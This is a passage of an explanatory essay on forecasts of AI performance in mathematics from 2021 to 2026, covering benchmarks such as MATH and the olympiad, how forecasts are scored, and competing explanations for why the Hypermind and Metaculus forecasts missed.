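# Why forecasters underestimated AI progress in mathematics, and what this teaches about forecasting AI capabilities

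## The tests, the forecasts and how a forecast is scored

AI forecasting means predicting, in numbers, what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Mathematics has been one of its main testing grounds since 2021, partly because mathematical answers are either right or wrong, which leaves little room for dispute about how a forecast turned out. Between 2021 and 2026, several groups of forecasters predicted how well AI would do on mathematics tests and when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Their best known forecasts, for a test called MATH and for the olympiad medal, underestimated progress, meaning that they expected a lower score or a later date than the actual one. Some other forecasts were accurate, and a few overestimated progress.

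Most of the AI systems in this history are large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), and they answer a question by producing one token after another.

### Four tests of mathematical ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, marked in a fixed way so that researchers can compare systems from different years. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high school competitions, in five levels of difficulty. In a typical problem, the solver must count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven, because there is one pair of yellows and there are six pairs of mixed colours. Some problems are far easier. The sample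 in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large comparison of models, is to find the number of ways to choose *n* things out of *n*, which is 1.

A program marks MATH by checking only the final answer against the key. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40%. A three-time olympiad gold medallist got 90% and lost marks only through arithmetic errors. The sample was small, so these scores are only a rough comparison for the language models of 2021, which scored between 3.0% and 6.9%.

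*miniF2F* (Zheng, Han and Polu, 2021) requires a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every step. Zheng and colleagues took 488 problems from olympiads, other competitions, MATH, and school and undergraduate courses, and translated the statements into such languages by hand. In one problem, from a multiple-choice paper of 2000, two non-zero numbers *a* and *b* satisfy *ab* = *a* − *b*, and contestants had to pick a possible value of *a*/*b* + *b*/*a* − *ab* from five options. In the Lean version, the task is to prove that the expression equals 2. The formal statement thus includes the answer and leaves only the proof, which is at times a much easier exercise, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge for "find all" problems. The collection is also weighted towards algebra and number theory, because geometry and combinatorics (counting and arranging) were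 hard to write formally in 2021.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students from more than 100 countries. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day to solve them. Each problem is worth up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Solutions must include complete proofs (International Mathematical Olympiad, *What is IMO?*), and human markers grade them. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noted in a preview of that year's contest that a correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point. The preview describes a hard problem from 2024, in which contestants had to prove that any function with one stated property must also have another. A natural first step is to notice that such a function never takes the same value twice, but the later steps are harder.

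The score needed for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) changes from year to year, which matters for forecasting an AI medal. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, the jury sets the medal lines once it knows the scores, and at most about half the contestants receive medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3. The gold line was 24 points in 2021, 34 in 2022, 32 in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, according to the IMO's *Results*, and 29 in 2026, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Four perfect solutions, worth 28 points, would have won gold in 2021 but in none of the next five years. Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" because the line depends on what human contestants found hard, and different things are hard for AI systems.

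FrontierMath consists of 338 problems well above school level. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the problems are original, mathematicians wrote and vetted them, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours, while the hardest take days. The 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the 43 in Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The model submits a short piece of Python code that returns the answer, often a whole number, and a program checks the answer without grading a proof. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of the problems private, though OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before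 and after that month are not from quite the same test.

### Who forecasts, and in what form

Some forecasts come from crowd platforms such as Hypermind, which pay participants for accuracy. Others come from open platforms, where anyone can register and forecast. Metaculus, the best known of these, combines the individual forecasts into a community forecast. Researchers also commission forecasts from superforecasters and domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong record on earlier questions. Domain experts, in this case AI experts, may never have made a numerical forecast before.

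Many of the questions are about what score AI will reach by a given date, and a forecast on one of them means little unless we know when it was made. In December 2021, Barnett (2021) asked on Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?* The question drew 76 forecasters and closed on 1 January 2025 with a result of 94.8%. Its page now shows a community figure of 95%, but this is probably the crowd's last value, from a time when the answer was all but known, and it doesn't show what people expected in 2021.

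Other questions are about the date of a milestone, such as the first olympiad gold medal for an AI, or the probability of a yes/no event. For example, before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three of the six problems. Each form can be converted into the other. A forecaster whose median estimate for a milestone is the end of 2030 gives it a 50% chance of happening by then, and a forecaster who spreads probability over all possible dates has also given the probability that the milestone will happen by each date.

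### How to judge a forecast

A point forecast is a single best guess, usually the median, which is the value that the forecaster thinks the truth is equally likely to fall above or below. It should be based on a forecast distribution, the probabilities that the forecaster assigns to all the possible outcomes. Once the outcome is known, its percentile is its position in that distribution. An outcome at the 80th percentile had 80% of the forecaster's probability below it.

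Suppose a forecaster predicts the best score on a test a year ahead. Her median is 30%, and she gives a 15% chance to a score above 45% and a 5% chance to a score above 60%. If the score is 45%, her median was 15 points too low, but the forecast may still have been good, because she expected a result at least that high about one time in seven. A score of 70% would be stronger evidence against the forecast, because it is above 60%, her 95th percentile.

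Even a perfect forecaster will see outcomes she gave a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so this result counts against her forecast without proving it was bad. Suppose a rival had given a 25% chance to scores above 60%. He gave the actual outcome five times the probability she did, so a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour his forecast five to one.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Judging calibration takes a number of forecasts. If three outcomes out of ten land above the forecaster's 95th percentile, bad luck is a poor explanation, because a well calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about one time in 90. But that calculation assumes the ten questions are independent. If a single development, such as a new training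 method, raises all ten scores together, the ten results provide little more information than one.

Platforms grade forecasts with a scoring rule. A common one for yes/no questions is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, while a forecast of 5% scores 0.90 if it happens and 0.0025 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* = *q*, so she does best by stating the probability she believes. For forecasts of a test score or a date, a platform can instead use the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster placed on the true value. Under this rule, a wide distribution scores slightly worse than a narrow one when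 the median is right and much better when the median is far off.

Percentages are also an awkward scale for measuring progress. A system that goes from 50% to 59% and one that goes from 90% to 99% both gain nine points, but the first eliminates 18% of its errors and the second eliminates 90%. Log-odds correct for this. They are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score as a fraction. A score of 50% converts to 0, 90% to ln 9, or about 2.2, and 99% to ln 99, or about 4.6, so the step from 90% to 99% is slightly longer than the step from 50% to 90%. Near the maximum score, a few mistakes in the answer key can change the log-odds a lot. The benchmark is normally close to saturation by then, meaning that the best systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them.

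### Four methods behind the scores

In 2021 a standard way to improve a language model was to make it larger. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend on MATH and found that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach even 40%. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, had about 10¹¹. They concluded that large gains would require new algorithms.

Chain-of-thought reasoning means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out steps lets it do more computation before it answers, and each step can build on the earlier ones. A tester can prompt this by placing several solved problems before the new one. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* has a setting that includes the full worked solution to each solved problem, for the model to imitate.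 When Hendrycks and colleagues had their models write out solutions first, however, accuracy fell. Training the models on worked solutions raised accuracy by 10% in relative terms, but in early 2021 the models could not yet benefit from steps they had written themselves.

With majority voting, the model attempts the same problem many times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and a program submits the most frequent final answer. If the model reaches the right answer in 40% of its attempts and no single wrong answer in more than 10%, a vote over 100 attempts is right almost every time. Voting backfires when the most common answer is wrong. It also needs short answers that a program can compare, so it suits MATH but not olympiad proofs.

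Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards changes the model itself. Developers collect many problems with known answers, and the model attempts each one many times. A program checks the final answers, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of text that led to correct answers more probable. No human has to write out a solution, but a matching answer earns the reward even if the reasoning was faulty. Epoch AI observed in 2025 that such training relied heavily on problems with short answers, and that language models were correspondingly weaker at proofs. Writing proofs in a formal language can avoid this problem, because a program such as Lean can check the whole argument.

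Test-time compute is the computation that a system uses while answering, rather than during training. Longer chains of thought and repeated attempts both use more of it. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect on miniF2F with a language model trained to write Lean proofs. The same model proved 24.6% of the test statements with one attempt per problem and 29.2% with eight attempts, where a single success was enough. FrontierMath's current rules allow a model up to a million tokens per problem, counting both what it reads and what it writes. A forecaster who predicts the best score by a given date is therefore also guessing how much computation somebody will be willing to use on the answers.

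## Three readings of the misses

People who agree on what forecasters predicted and what happened still draw different lessons from the misses. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine learning professor who commissioned the 2021 forecasts for MATH, raised the issue early in his 2022 talk *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, which covered what people should and should not conclude from the miss. Three readings have since emerged, and they lead to different advice for anyone forecasting AI today.

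### General lag

The general-lag reading is that forecasters underestimate AI progress in every area, most clearly in mathematics. Ajeya Cotra made this case in an influential 2023 essay for Planned Obsolescence, co-drafted with Kelsey Piper. Cotra wrote that in 2021 most people were "systematically and severely underestimating progress in language models".

Cotra had evidence besides MATH. Forecasts in Steinhardt's contest were also far too low for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from school to professional level. In mid-2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, had asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach a list of milestones. Within months, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had reached several that the researchers expected to take years, such as writing an essay for a high school history class. Cotra also reported that many academics had told her privately that GPT-4's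 programming and reasoning surprised them, even after they had seen ChatGPT. These reports are weak evidence, since people who expected the progress had less reason to mention it.

Her essay also contains a possible cause. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and domain experts predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. Cotra thought the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A forecaster who underestimates spending will probably also underestimate the resulting models, and not just in mathematics.

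According to this argument, forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics and in other abilities of language models in the same years because they failed to allow for how fast spending and ability were growing. That reason is not specific to mathematics, so the conclusion is that forecasts of other AI capabilities should go up too. Cotra was a little more careful. She conceded that machine learning researchers had become better at forecasting MATH and MMLU after 2022, though she added, "I think many experts will soon be surprised yet again."

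Some later safety writing leaves less room for that concession. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) wrote that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade". They cite the MATH miss, the 2022 survey and sudden jumps on other tests in late 2024, and conclude that unpredictability makes every other AI risk worse because safety measures arrive late. They also count 2023 as another year of underestimates, citing Steinhardt's own forecasts, but the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had slightly overestimated progress. They say experts did worse than other forecasters that year, but Steinhardt had concluded the opposite.

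The forecaster Eli Lifland drew a more modest conclusion. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, he wrote that he had to adjust his intuitions because of MATH, and gave this as one of several reasons for moving his median date for human-level AI earlier, to 2050.

The gains of 2025 and 2026 gave new support to the general-lag reading. A column in Mint in October 2026 called mathematics the easiest way to understand how far AI systems had come "and how badly people have underestimated them". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the columnist that "people are really bad at internalizing exponentials", including people inside his own company. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson added that progress exceeds your expectations even after you correct them for the last surprise. Chen's colleague Bubeck gave a technical reason in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain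 why math is the road to AGI*, saying that other sciences should follow because the training methods are general. Chen and Bubeck both have a commercial interest in these claims being true.

Cotra has since extended the argument to software, using her own forecasts. METR, where she now works, measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the system completes about half the time. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. She changed her mind because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the year had ten months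 left, so her January forecast had not yet been proved wrong.

### Special domain

On the special-domain reading, AI progressed quickly in mathematics because a computer can check the answers automatically and with little effort. Few would deny that the answers are easy to check, but how much of the progress this explains is controversial.

Jacob Hilton, who works on theoretical AI alignment, made the case after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad. The argument in Hilton's *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025) rests on four premises:

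1. A program can check mathematical answers and formal proofs, so it can supervise the training.
2. In other fields with cheap automatic supervision, such as board games and video games, researchers needed relatively little effort to produce superhuman AI.
3. Automatic supervision seems to have driven much of the recent progress in mathematics.
4. Progress has been slower where performance is hard to verify. Hilton's example is managing a small business.

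He concluded that for several years in the late 2020s or early 2030s, AI could plausibly be "vastly superhuman" at mathematics and still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. By "vastly superhuman" he meant able to prove or disprove, in a couple of hours, any statement that a human mathematician could have settled in, say, ten years. He set aside the possibilities that AI speeds up its own development and that a catastrophe or an agreed slowdown stops AI development.

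Hilton also thought the other fields could quite plausibly take two to five years or more to catch up. His reason was that, where no program can check the work, developers may have to collect feedback from long, expensive real-world tasks, and they would first have to build the means to do so.

Hilton's argument is a forecast about technology. He did note that progress in mathematics had at times exceeded "almost all forecasters' reasonable expectations", but his argument yields a lesson about forecasting only with a fifth premise, that forecasters went wrong because they underrated the effect of automatic checking. If that is true, they should raise their forecasts for mathematics and other work that a program can check, but the misses give them no reason to change their other forecasts.

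It isn't obvious which other work that is. Hilton expected easy-to-check software tasks to stay close to mathematics and vaguer ones to lag. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" means software engineering) roughly estimates this gap. Time horizons on a class of easily verified software tasks seemed to be around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, while the author had expected them to be about four times longer. That suggests the divide falls within software, between tasks that are easy to verify and tasks that aren't. But the author had underestimated progress even on the easily verified tasks, and he responded by raising his forecast for AI progress as a whole in 2026, which is closer to what Cotra would advise.

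One reader disagreed with Hilton, arguing that the 2025 olympiad results probably came from AI getting better at checking proofs written in ordinary rather than formal language. If that skill extends to other work that is fairly easy to check, the reader argued, AI will improve at that work too, including some that matters for AI research and the economy. Hilton agreed about the olympiad, but thought that known answers or reference solutions had probably still been important and that most tasks in the wider economy were hard to check. He also saw "a significant possibility" that reasoning learned in mathematics transfers to other abilities, but noted that specialised mathematical skill seems to transfer little in humans.

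Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has questioned whether research mathematics is special. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Litt listed obstacles to high-quality research by AI, including long-term planning, consistency and "unclear rewards", and observed that many of them also keep AI from doing other jobs. He repeated the point in an interview, Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. Models could not yet do anything that takes a person six months, he said, and "I don't think there's anything special about math in this regard." By October 2026, Mint was reporting that an OpenAI model had solved several hundred open problems. If Litt was right that other jobs share these obstacles, AI should be becoming able to do other long and difficult work at about the same time.

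### Few surprises

The few-surprises reading is harder to attribute to anyone, because it can draw on the findings of several people, none of whom makes the whole argument. It starts from how little evidence the famous misses provide. The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU came from one contest, had the same target date, and concerned what language models could do. A single development could make both forecasts wrong, so the misses are not independent. People who retell the story also choose which results to include. The contest covered four benchmarks, and progress was slower than forecast on one that is usually left out, a test of image recognition.

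Later forecasts were often good. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reviewed the next round and found that the Metaculus crowd and his own predictions had held up well. At least some other AI experts also did well, though they may have put too little probability in the tails. Superforecasters were still "too bearish on progress", which supports the general-lag reading, but only for one group of forecasters. Epoch AI looked back at a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecasts for AI benchmarks were mostly close, with misses in both directions. Many of the 421 participants already expected very fast progress, so their success shows that good forecasts were possible but is weak evidence of what a typical forecaster would have predicted.

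Some people expected too much progress. AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, and its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that actual progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, likewise found that predictions about 2025 had mostly been too high. It warned of a selection effect, because people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect impressive AI. A list of famous underestimates has the opposite selection effect, because it leaves out people who expected too much.

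Grace's surveys of researchers fit this reading better than Cotra's essay would suggest. She had put the same questions to 352 experts in 2016, and *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) graded both rounds. The 2016 experts had placed six milestones too early and six too late, with "no consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism". Of the milestones in the 2022 survey, nine came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. But the earliest median date in that survey was 2024, so any error Alexander could see in 2023 had to be an underestimate. Some of the nine, such as champion-level poker, had happened before the survey went out. The five milestones that ChatGPT reached are better evidence of a real failure, because the experts had expected them to take between four and ten years and they took three months.

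Alexander attributed the misses to experts' tendency to name a similar number of years whenever they are asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later, about half the six-year shift expected if forecasters always said "in ten years". This habit leads them to underestimate progress when it is fast and overestimate it when it stalls.

A forecaster can work on faults like that one. Steinhardt thought that "most novice forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% confidence interval needs to be", and said practice had helped him do better in the tails. When reasoning about MATH, he had listed several ways models might improve but forgotten that bigger models would also train on more data. He took this as a reminder to leave room for causes he hadn't listed. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI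 in 2027 and 2030. It was too early to score the answers, but he judged from their distribution that his readers were probably overconfident.

On this reading, the well-known misses are few, related and unrepresentative, later forecasts erred in both directions, and the errors had ordinary methodological causes. If so, forecasters should widen their distributions and improve their technique, but not routinely shift their medians upward.

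### Where they part

Suppose the same forecaster, with a median of 30% and a 5% chance of a score above 60%, is predicting the result of a test about running a small business. If forecasters lag in general, she should raise her median, perhaps to 40%. If mathematics is special, the misses there give her no reason to change her forecast. If the misses were a few related surprises, she should keep the median at 30% but spread her probability more widely, with perhaps a 12% chance of a score above 60% and a higher chance of very low scores too. Which response is right depends on three questions.

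**Do the misses share a cause?** The jump on MATH in 2022 came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text. OpenAI's first reasoning model did not come until 2024. Cotra's case is stronger if growth in spending drove both advances, while Hilton's is stronger if the second depended on automatic checking. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that progress has sped up on a mathematics index, a general capability index and METR's time horizon, apparently because of reasoning models. This suggests a cause that extends beyond mathematics, though perhaps not far, since METR's tasks are in software. If the misses do share a cause, there were fewer independent failures, which supports the few-surprises reading.

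The misses could reflect a systematic bias or over-confidence, which produce different patterns. If forecasters' distributions are merely too narrow, too many results will fall in both tails, whereas if forecasters systematically underestimate progress, well over half of the results will land above their medians. Telling these apart requires a set of questions chosen before the answers were known, including the ones nobody remembers, and enough time to count milestones that arrive later than forecast. The answer may differ between superforecasters, AI experts and open crowds.

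**Is mathematics representative?** Proving that forecasts of AI in mathematics were biased would not be enough to correct forecasts of AI in medicine or management. We would also need to know whether forecasters were equally wrong about fields where checking work is slow or expensive, and how much training a model on mathematics improves its performance in those fields.

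## The MATH benchmark forecasts, 2021 to 2025

The best-known forecasting error came from a contest that Steinhardt's research group commissioned from Hypermind. It ran from August to the end of September 2021. The 60 to 70 entrants predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 on each of four benchmarks: MATH, the multiple-choice test MMLU and two tests of computer vision. Two further questions covered how much computing power countries and organisations would use for AI experiments. Entrants submitted a probability distribution for each date, and Hypermind combined these into a crowd forecast. Prizes totalled $30,000, from $3,000 for the 2022 questions up to $12,000 for the 2025 questions.

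The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The crowd's median forecasts were 12.7% for June 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. These forecasts now look low, but in 2021 Steinhardt thought they were high. He wrote that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half of the problems, and he wasn't sure that his own range would have reached 50%. He extrapolated the crowd's trend to about 80% by 2028 and wrote, "This still just seems wild to me". He nevertheless assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong, and he raised his expectations for AI progress over the next four years.

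Lifland entered the contest and thought the crowd was too optimistic. He called MATH "an extremely challenging dataset", and his forecasts were slower than the crowd's on every question about the speed of progress. He thought Steinhardt was deferring too much to a crowd that, as far as he could tell, anyone could join. Cotra's essay for Planned Obsolescence calls the same entrants superforecasters, which makes the group that failed sound more select than it was.

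Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They gave roughly a 25% chance to a score above 50.3%, so their median was lower than that. This hand-picked team expected slower progress than the open Hypermind crowd, whose median for 2025 was already 52%.

### The size of the miss

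On 30 June 2022, the day the first questions resolved, Google published a score of 50.3% for its model Minerva, 37.6 points above the crowd's median forecast.

The forecast was also far off in time. A straight line between the crowd's medians for June 2024 and June 2025 reaches 50.3% around the end of May 2025. The actual score of 50.3% came about two years and eleven months earlier, less than a year after the forecasts were made.

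Log-odds give a fairer measure of how much faster progress was than expected. The starting score of 6.9% converts to ln(0.069/0.931), or −2.60, the forecast of 12.7% to −1.93, and the result of 50.3% to 0.01. The crowd expected a rise of 0.67, and the actual rise was 2.61, about 3.9 times as much. In percentage points, the crowd expected a gain of 5.8, and the actual gain was 43.4, about 7.5 times as much. Log-odds roughly halve that ratio, but the miss is still very large. The record rose almost as much in less than a year as the crowd had expected in four years, since its median forecast for 2025 was only 2.68 above the starting score.

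The table extends the comparison to all four dates, but its last two results are bounds. Barnett's question about the best score by the start of 2025 resolved at 94.8%. Because the best score to date can never decrease, it was at most 94.8% in June 2024 and at least 94.8% in June 2025.

| Date | Crowd's median in 2021 | Log-odds | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | – | – | 6.9% | −2.60 |
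| June 2022 | 12.7% | −1.93 | 50.3% | 0.01 |
| June 2023 | 21% | −1.32 | 69.6% | 0.83 |
| June 2024 | 31% | −0.80 | 69.6% to 94.8% | 0.83 to 2.90 |
| June 2025 | 52% | 0.08 | at least 94.8% | at least 2.90 |

Steinhardt read the crowd's medians as a forecast of accelerating progress, which they were in percentage points. In log-odds, however, the yearly steps were 0.67, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.88, close to a constant rate of 0.67 a year. The crowd failed to foresee Minerva's sudden jump in 2022, which accounts for a little under half of the total rise in log-odds between August 2021 and January 2025. The crowd also underestimated progress after that jump. The record rose by 0.82 in the year to June 2023 and by another 2.07 in the eighteen months to January 2025, both faster than 0.67 a year.

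The MATH result fell outside the crowd's 90% interval, and according to Planned Obsolescence, the crowd thought even a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The MMLU result was also outside the crowd's 90% interval, but the results on the two vision tests were inside it.

If Google had published Minerva one day later, the question would have resolved at about 7%, though Steinhardt heard that the choice of date was a coincidence. The crowd's median of 12.7% would then have been a slight overestimate, and the first year's results would not have revealed a problem with the MATH forecasts. The problem would have shown up a year later, when the best score was 69.6% and the crowd's original median was 21%. The outcome of a question about a record on a fixed day depends heavily on when laboratories publish, particularly if only a few are trying to break the record.

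### Whether the contest was at fault

Steinhardt considered several ways the contest itself might have produced bad forecasts, including prizes that were too small. Each benchmark had a pool of $5,000, which came to about $20 per entrant for each date. The $3,000 for 2022 covered six questions, so an entrant could expect only about $8 for a careful forecast of the MATH score that June, the first date.

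Another was Hypermind's interface, which on some questions limited how wide a distribution an entrant could submit. Lifland complained at the time that he would have given his forecasts much longer tails if he could. If the limit had made the crowd's distribution artificially narrow, the miss would be weaker evidence of what forecasters believed.

But the limit cannot explain much of the miss on MATH. Lifland later said he had not reached the maximum width on the 2022 question. He would probably have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined several distributions, as Metaculus allows, but he was 90% confident the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. For MMLU, where the miss was smaller, he thought there was a 40% chance a better interface would have brought the result inside his 90% interval. The crowd's MATH forecast is consistent with his view. The crowd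 thought a score of 20%, about 7 points above its median, was extremely unlikely, and the result was nearly 38 points above the median. Its distribution would have had to be about five times as wide to make the result no more surprising than a score of 20%.

The Samotsvety forecast is good evidence against all three explanations. The third is that the entrants lacked skill, since the best forecasters may have stayed away and those who took part may have been more used to geopolitics. Steinhardt chose Samotsvety for its record and paid it well, and the group used a program that accepted a distribution of any shape. Even so, 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, and would presumably have been much further into the tail of any forecast it made for 2022.

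It is less clear whether the evidence available in 2021 justified more uncertainty, but one reader of Steinhardt's review argued that it did. Researchers had tried only a few models and methods on MATH, and the scores were so low that the models might not have understood the questions. A new benchmark in that state leaves a lot of room for quick gains, and the reader thought that even a score of 80% had deserved more than a 5% chance. He pointed to LAMBADA, a test in which a model must predict the last word of a passage. The best score on it rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction, and that rise of 2.50 in log-odds is almost the same as the jump on MATH. The reader admitted that he was arguing with hindsight. His example shows that a forecaster in 2021 could have found a precedent, but a single benchmark picked after the fact doesn't establish how common such jumps are.

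Steinhardt also suspected that most AI researchers would have done worse than the crowd. He had thought the crowd too optimistic himself, and he believed he expected faster progress than the typical researcher. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. None of this is strong evidence, because hardly any researchers had recorded a forecast in advance. Steinhardt invited them to record forecasts for the following year, and he published his own in July 2022.

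### The forecasts for 2023

Steinhardt produced his forecast in a one-hour meeting with his students and wrote down the reasoning, which makes it possible to see where the numbers came from. He approached the question in several ways:

- **Possible improvements.** The group listed changes that could raise Minerva's score, such as a better method than majority voting for choosing among its answers, more training on mathematical text and a better-trained base model. A gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, and a gain of 28 was possible. The middle estimate was 21, for a score of 71%.
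- **The trend.** The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021. At that rate it would reach 85% by June 2023. On other benchmarks, though, a big early gain had usually led to slower progress, and at 60% of the earlier pace the score would be 71%.
- **The rate of publication.** Judging by how often laboratories released record-setting language models or work on mathematics, there was a 12% chance of no significant progress at all.

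He also reminded himself that he had underestimated progress before. His first median forecast was 71%, but he raised it to 73% because the Metaculus community's median was 74%. He gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and a 10% chance to one above 90%.

A version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics scored 69.6%, which fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution. Metaculus had been 4.4 points too high. Hypermind's July 2022 median of 64.1% was 5.5 points too low, although the result was within the range its forecasters expected. Steinhardt's first median was the closest, so deferring to the crowd made his forecast slightly worse. A year earlier, most people would have found all three forecasts far too optimistic.

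Which of these forecasts were too high depended on a technicality. The paper behind the 69.6% also presented a better way of choosing among a model's answers than majority voting, which raised the score by about 10 points. That result did not count because the researchers had trained the method on data that the question's rules excluded. If it had counted, the score would have been about 80%, and both Steinhardt and Metaculus would have underestimated progress. Steinhardt's 80th percentile was 84%, so either result is consistent with his distribution. Because the direction of the error depended on this exclusion, the 2023 results don't show that forecasters had begun to overestimate progress in mathematics.

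He had not foreseen every cause of the gain, and his reasoning gave most weight to an improvement that was then disqualified. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he rated it "good but not great". He stressed that he was judging himself on only two forecasts, one for MATH and one for MMLU.

### Metaculus at a fixed distance

Metaculus has a good reputation for forecasting AI benchmarks, but closing values such as the 95% on Barnett's question can't show whether that reputation is deserved. A fair test uses forecasts that were all made the same length of time before the dates they are about.

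Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), a set of questions, covered the same June dates as the Hypermind contest. It opened on 4 July 2022, four days after Minerva's score came out. That month, Steinhardt recorded the community's median forecasts as 74% for 2023, 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025.

The crowd's one-year forecast was slightly too optimistic, but its three-year forecast was too pessimistic. It expected the best system of June 2025 to fail on 12% of the problems, and that system failed on at most 5.2%. Metaculus lists no result for June 2024, so we know only that the outcome for the two-year forecast was between 69.6% and 94.8%. The median forecast of 83% could have been too high or too low.

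The crowd's mistake about 2025 was to expect progress to slow down, as Steinhardt did. That was a sensible inference from other benchmarks. The crowd had accepted that MATH was much easier for language models than it had seemed, but its medians implied that the score, in log-odds, would rise by 1.03 in the first year, 0.54 in the second and 0.41 in the third. The score actually rose by 0.82 in the first year and 2.07 in the next eighteen months. The 2022 forecasters did far better than the 2021 ones, whose median for 2025 was 52%, but they started from a much higher score and had a year less to predict.

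Later forecasts weren't always more accurate, either. The community's median for the 2023 question rose from 74% to 76.3% by the time the question closed, but the result was below the lower quartile of 70.7%.

These comparisons also depend on which tools a system was allowed to use. In August 2023, researchers reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own code scored 84.3% on MATH. When a reader asked Steinhardt whether this counted, one of the benchmark's creators replied that it did not. He had excluded calculators and scripts in early 2022, in the discussion under Barnett's question, although he conceded that Steinhardt's questions might not contain the same restriction. The competitions that MATH draws on mostly forbid calculators, as did Hendrycks and colleagues' test of human solvers. Some of the problems also have only about a thousand possible answers, so a short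 script can solve them by trying every one, which shows little about mathematical ability.

The rule against using code makes sense, but it affects how accurate the forecasts look. If code had been allowed, the best score would have passed the community's 2022 median forecast for June 2024 about ten months early. Someone who wants to know how well AI can do mathematics in practice, with ordinary tools, might reasonably care more about that score than the official one.

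### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted a long list of outcomes related to global catastrophes, including the best MATH scores by 2024 and 2030. Only some of the experts specialised in AI. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first submitted forecasts on their own, then discussed the questions online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the participants debated again and revised their forecasts. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

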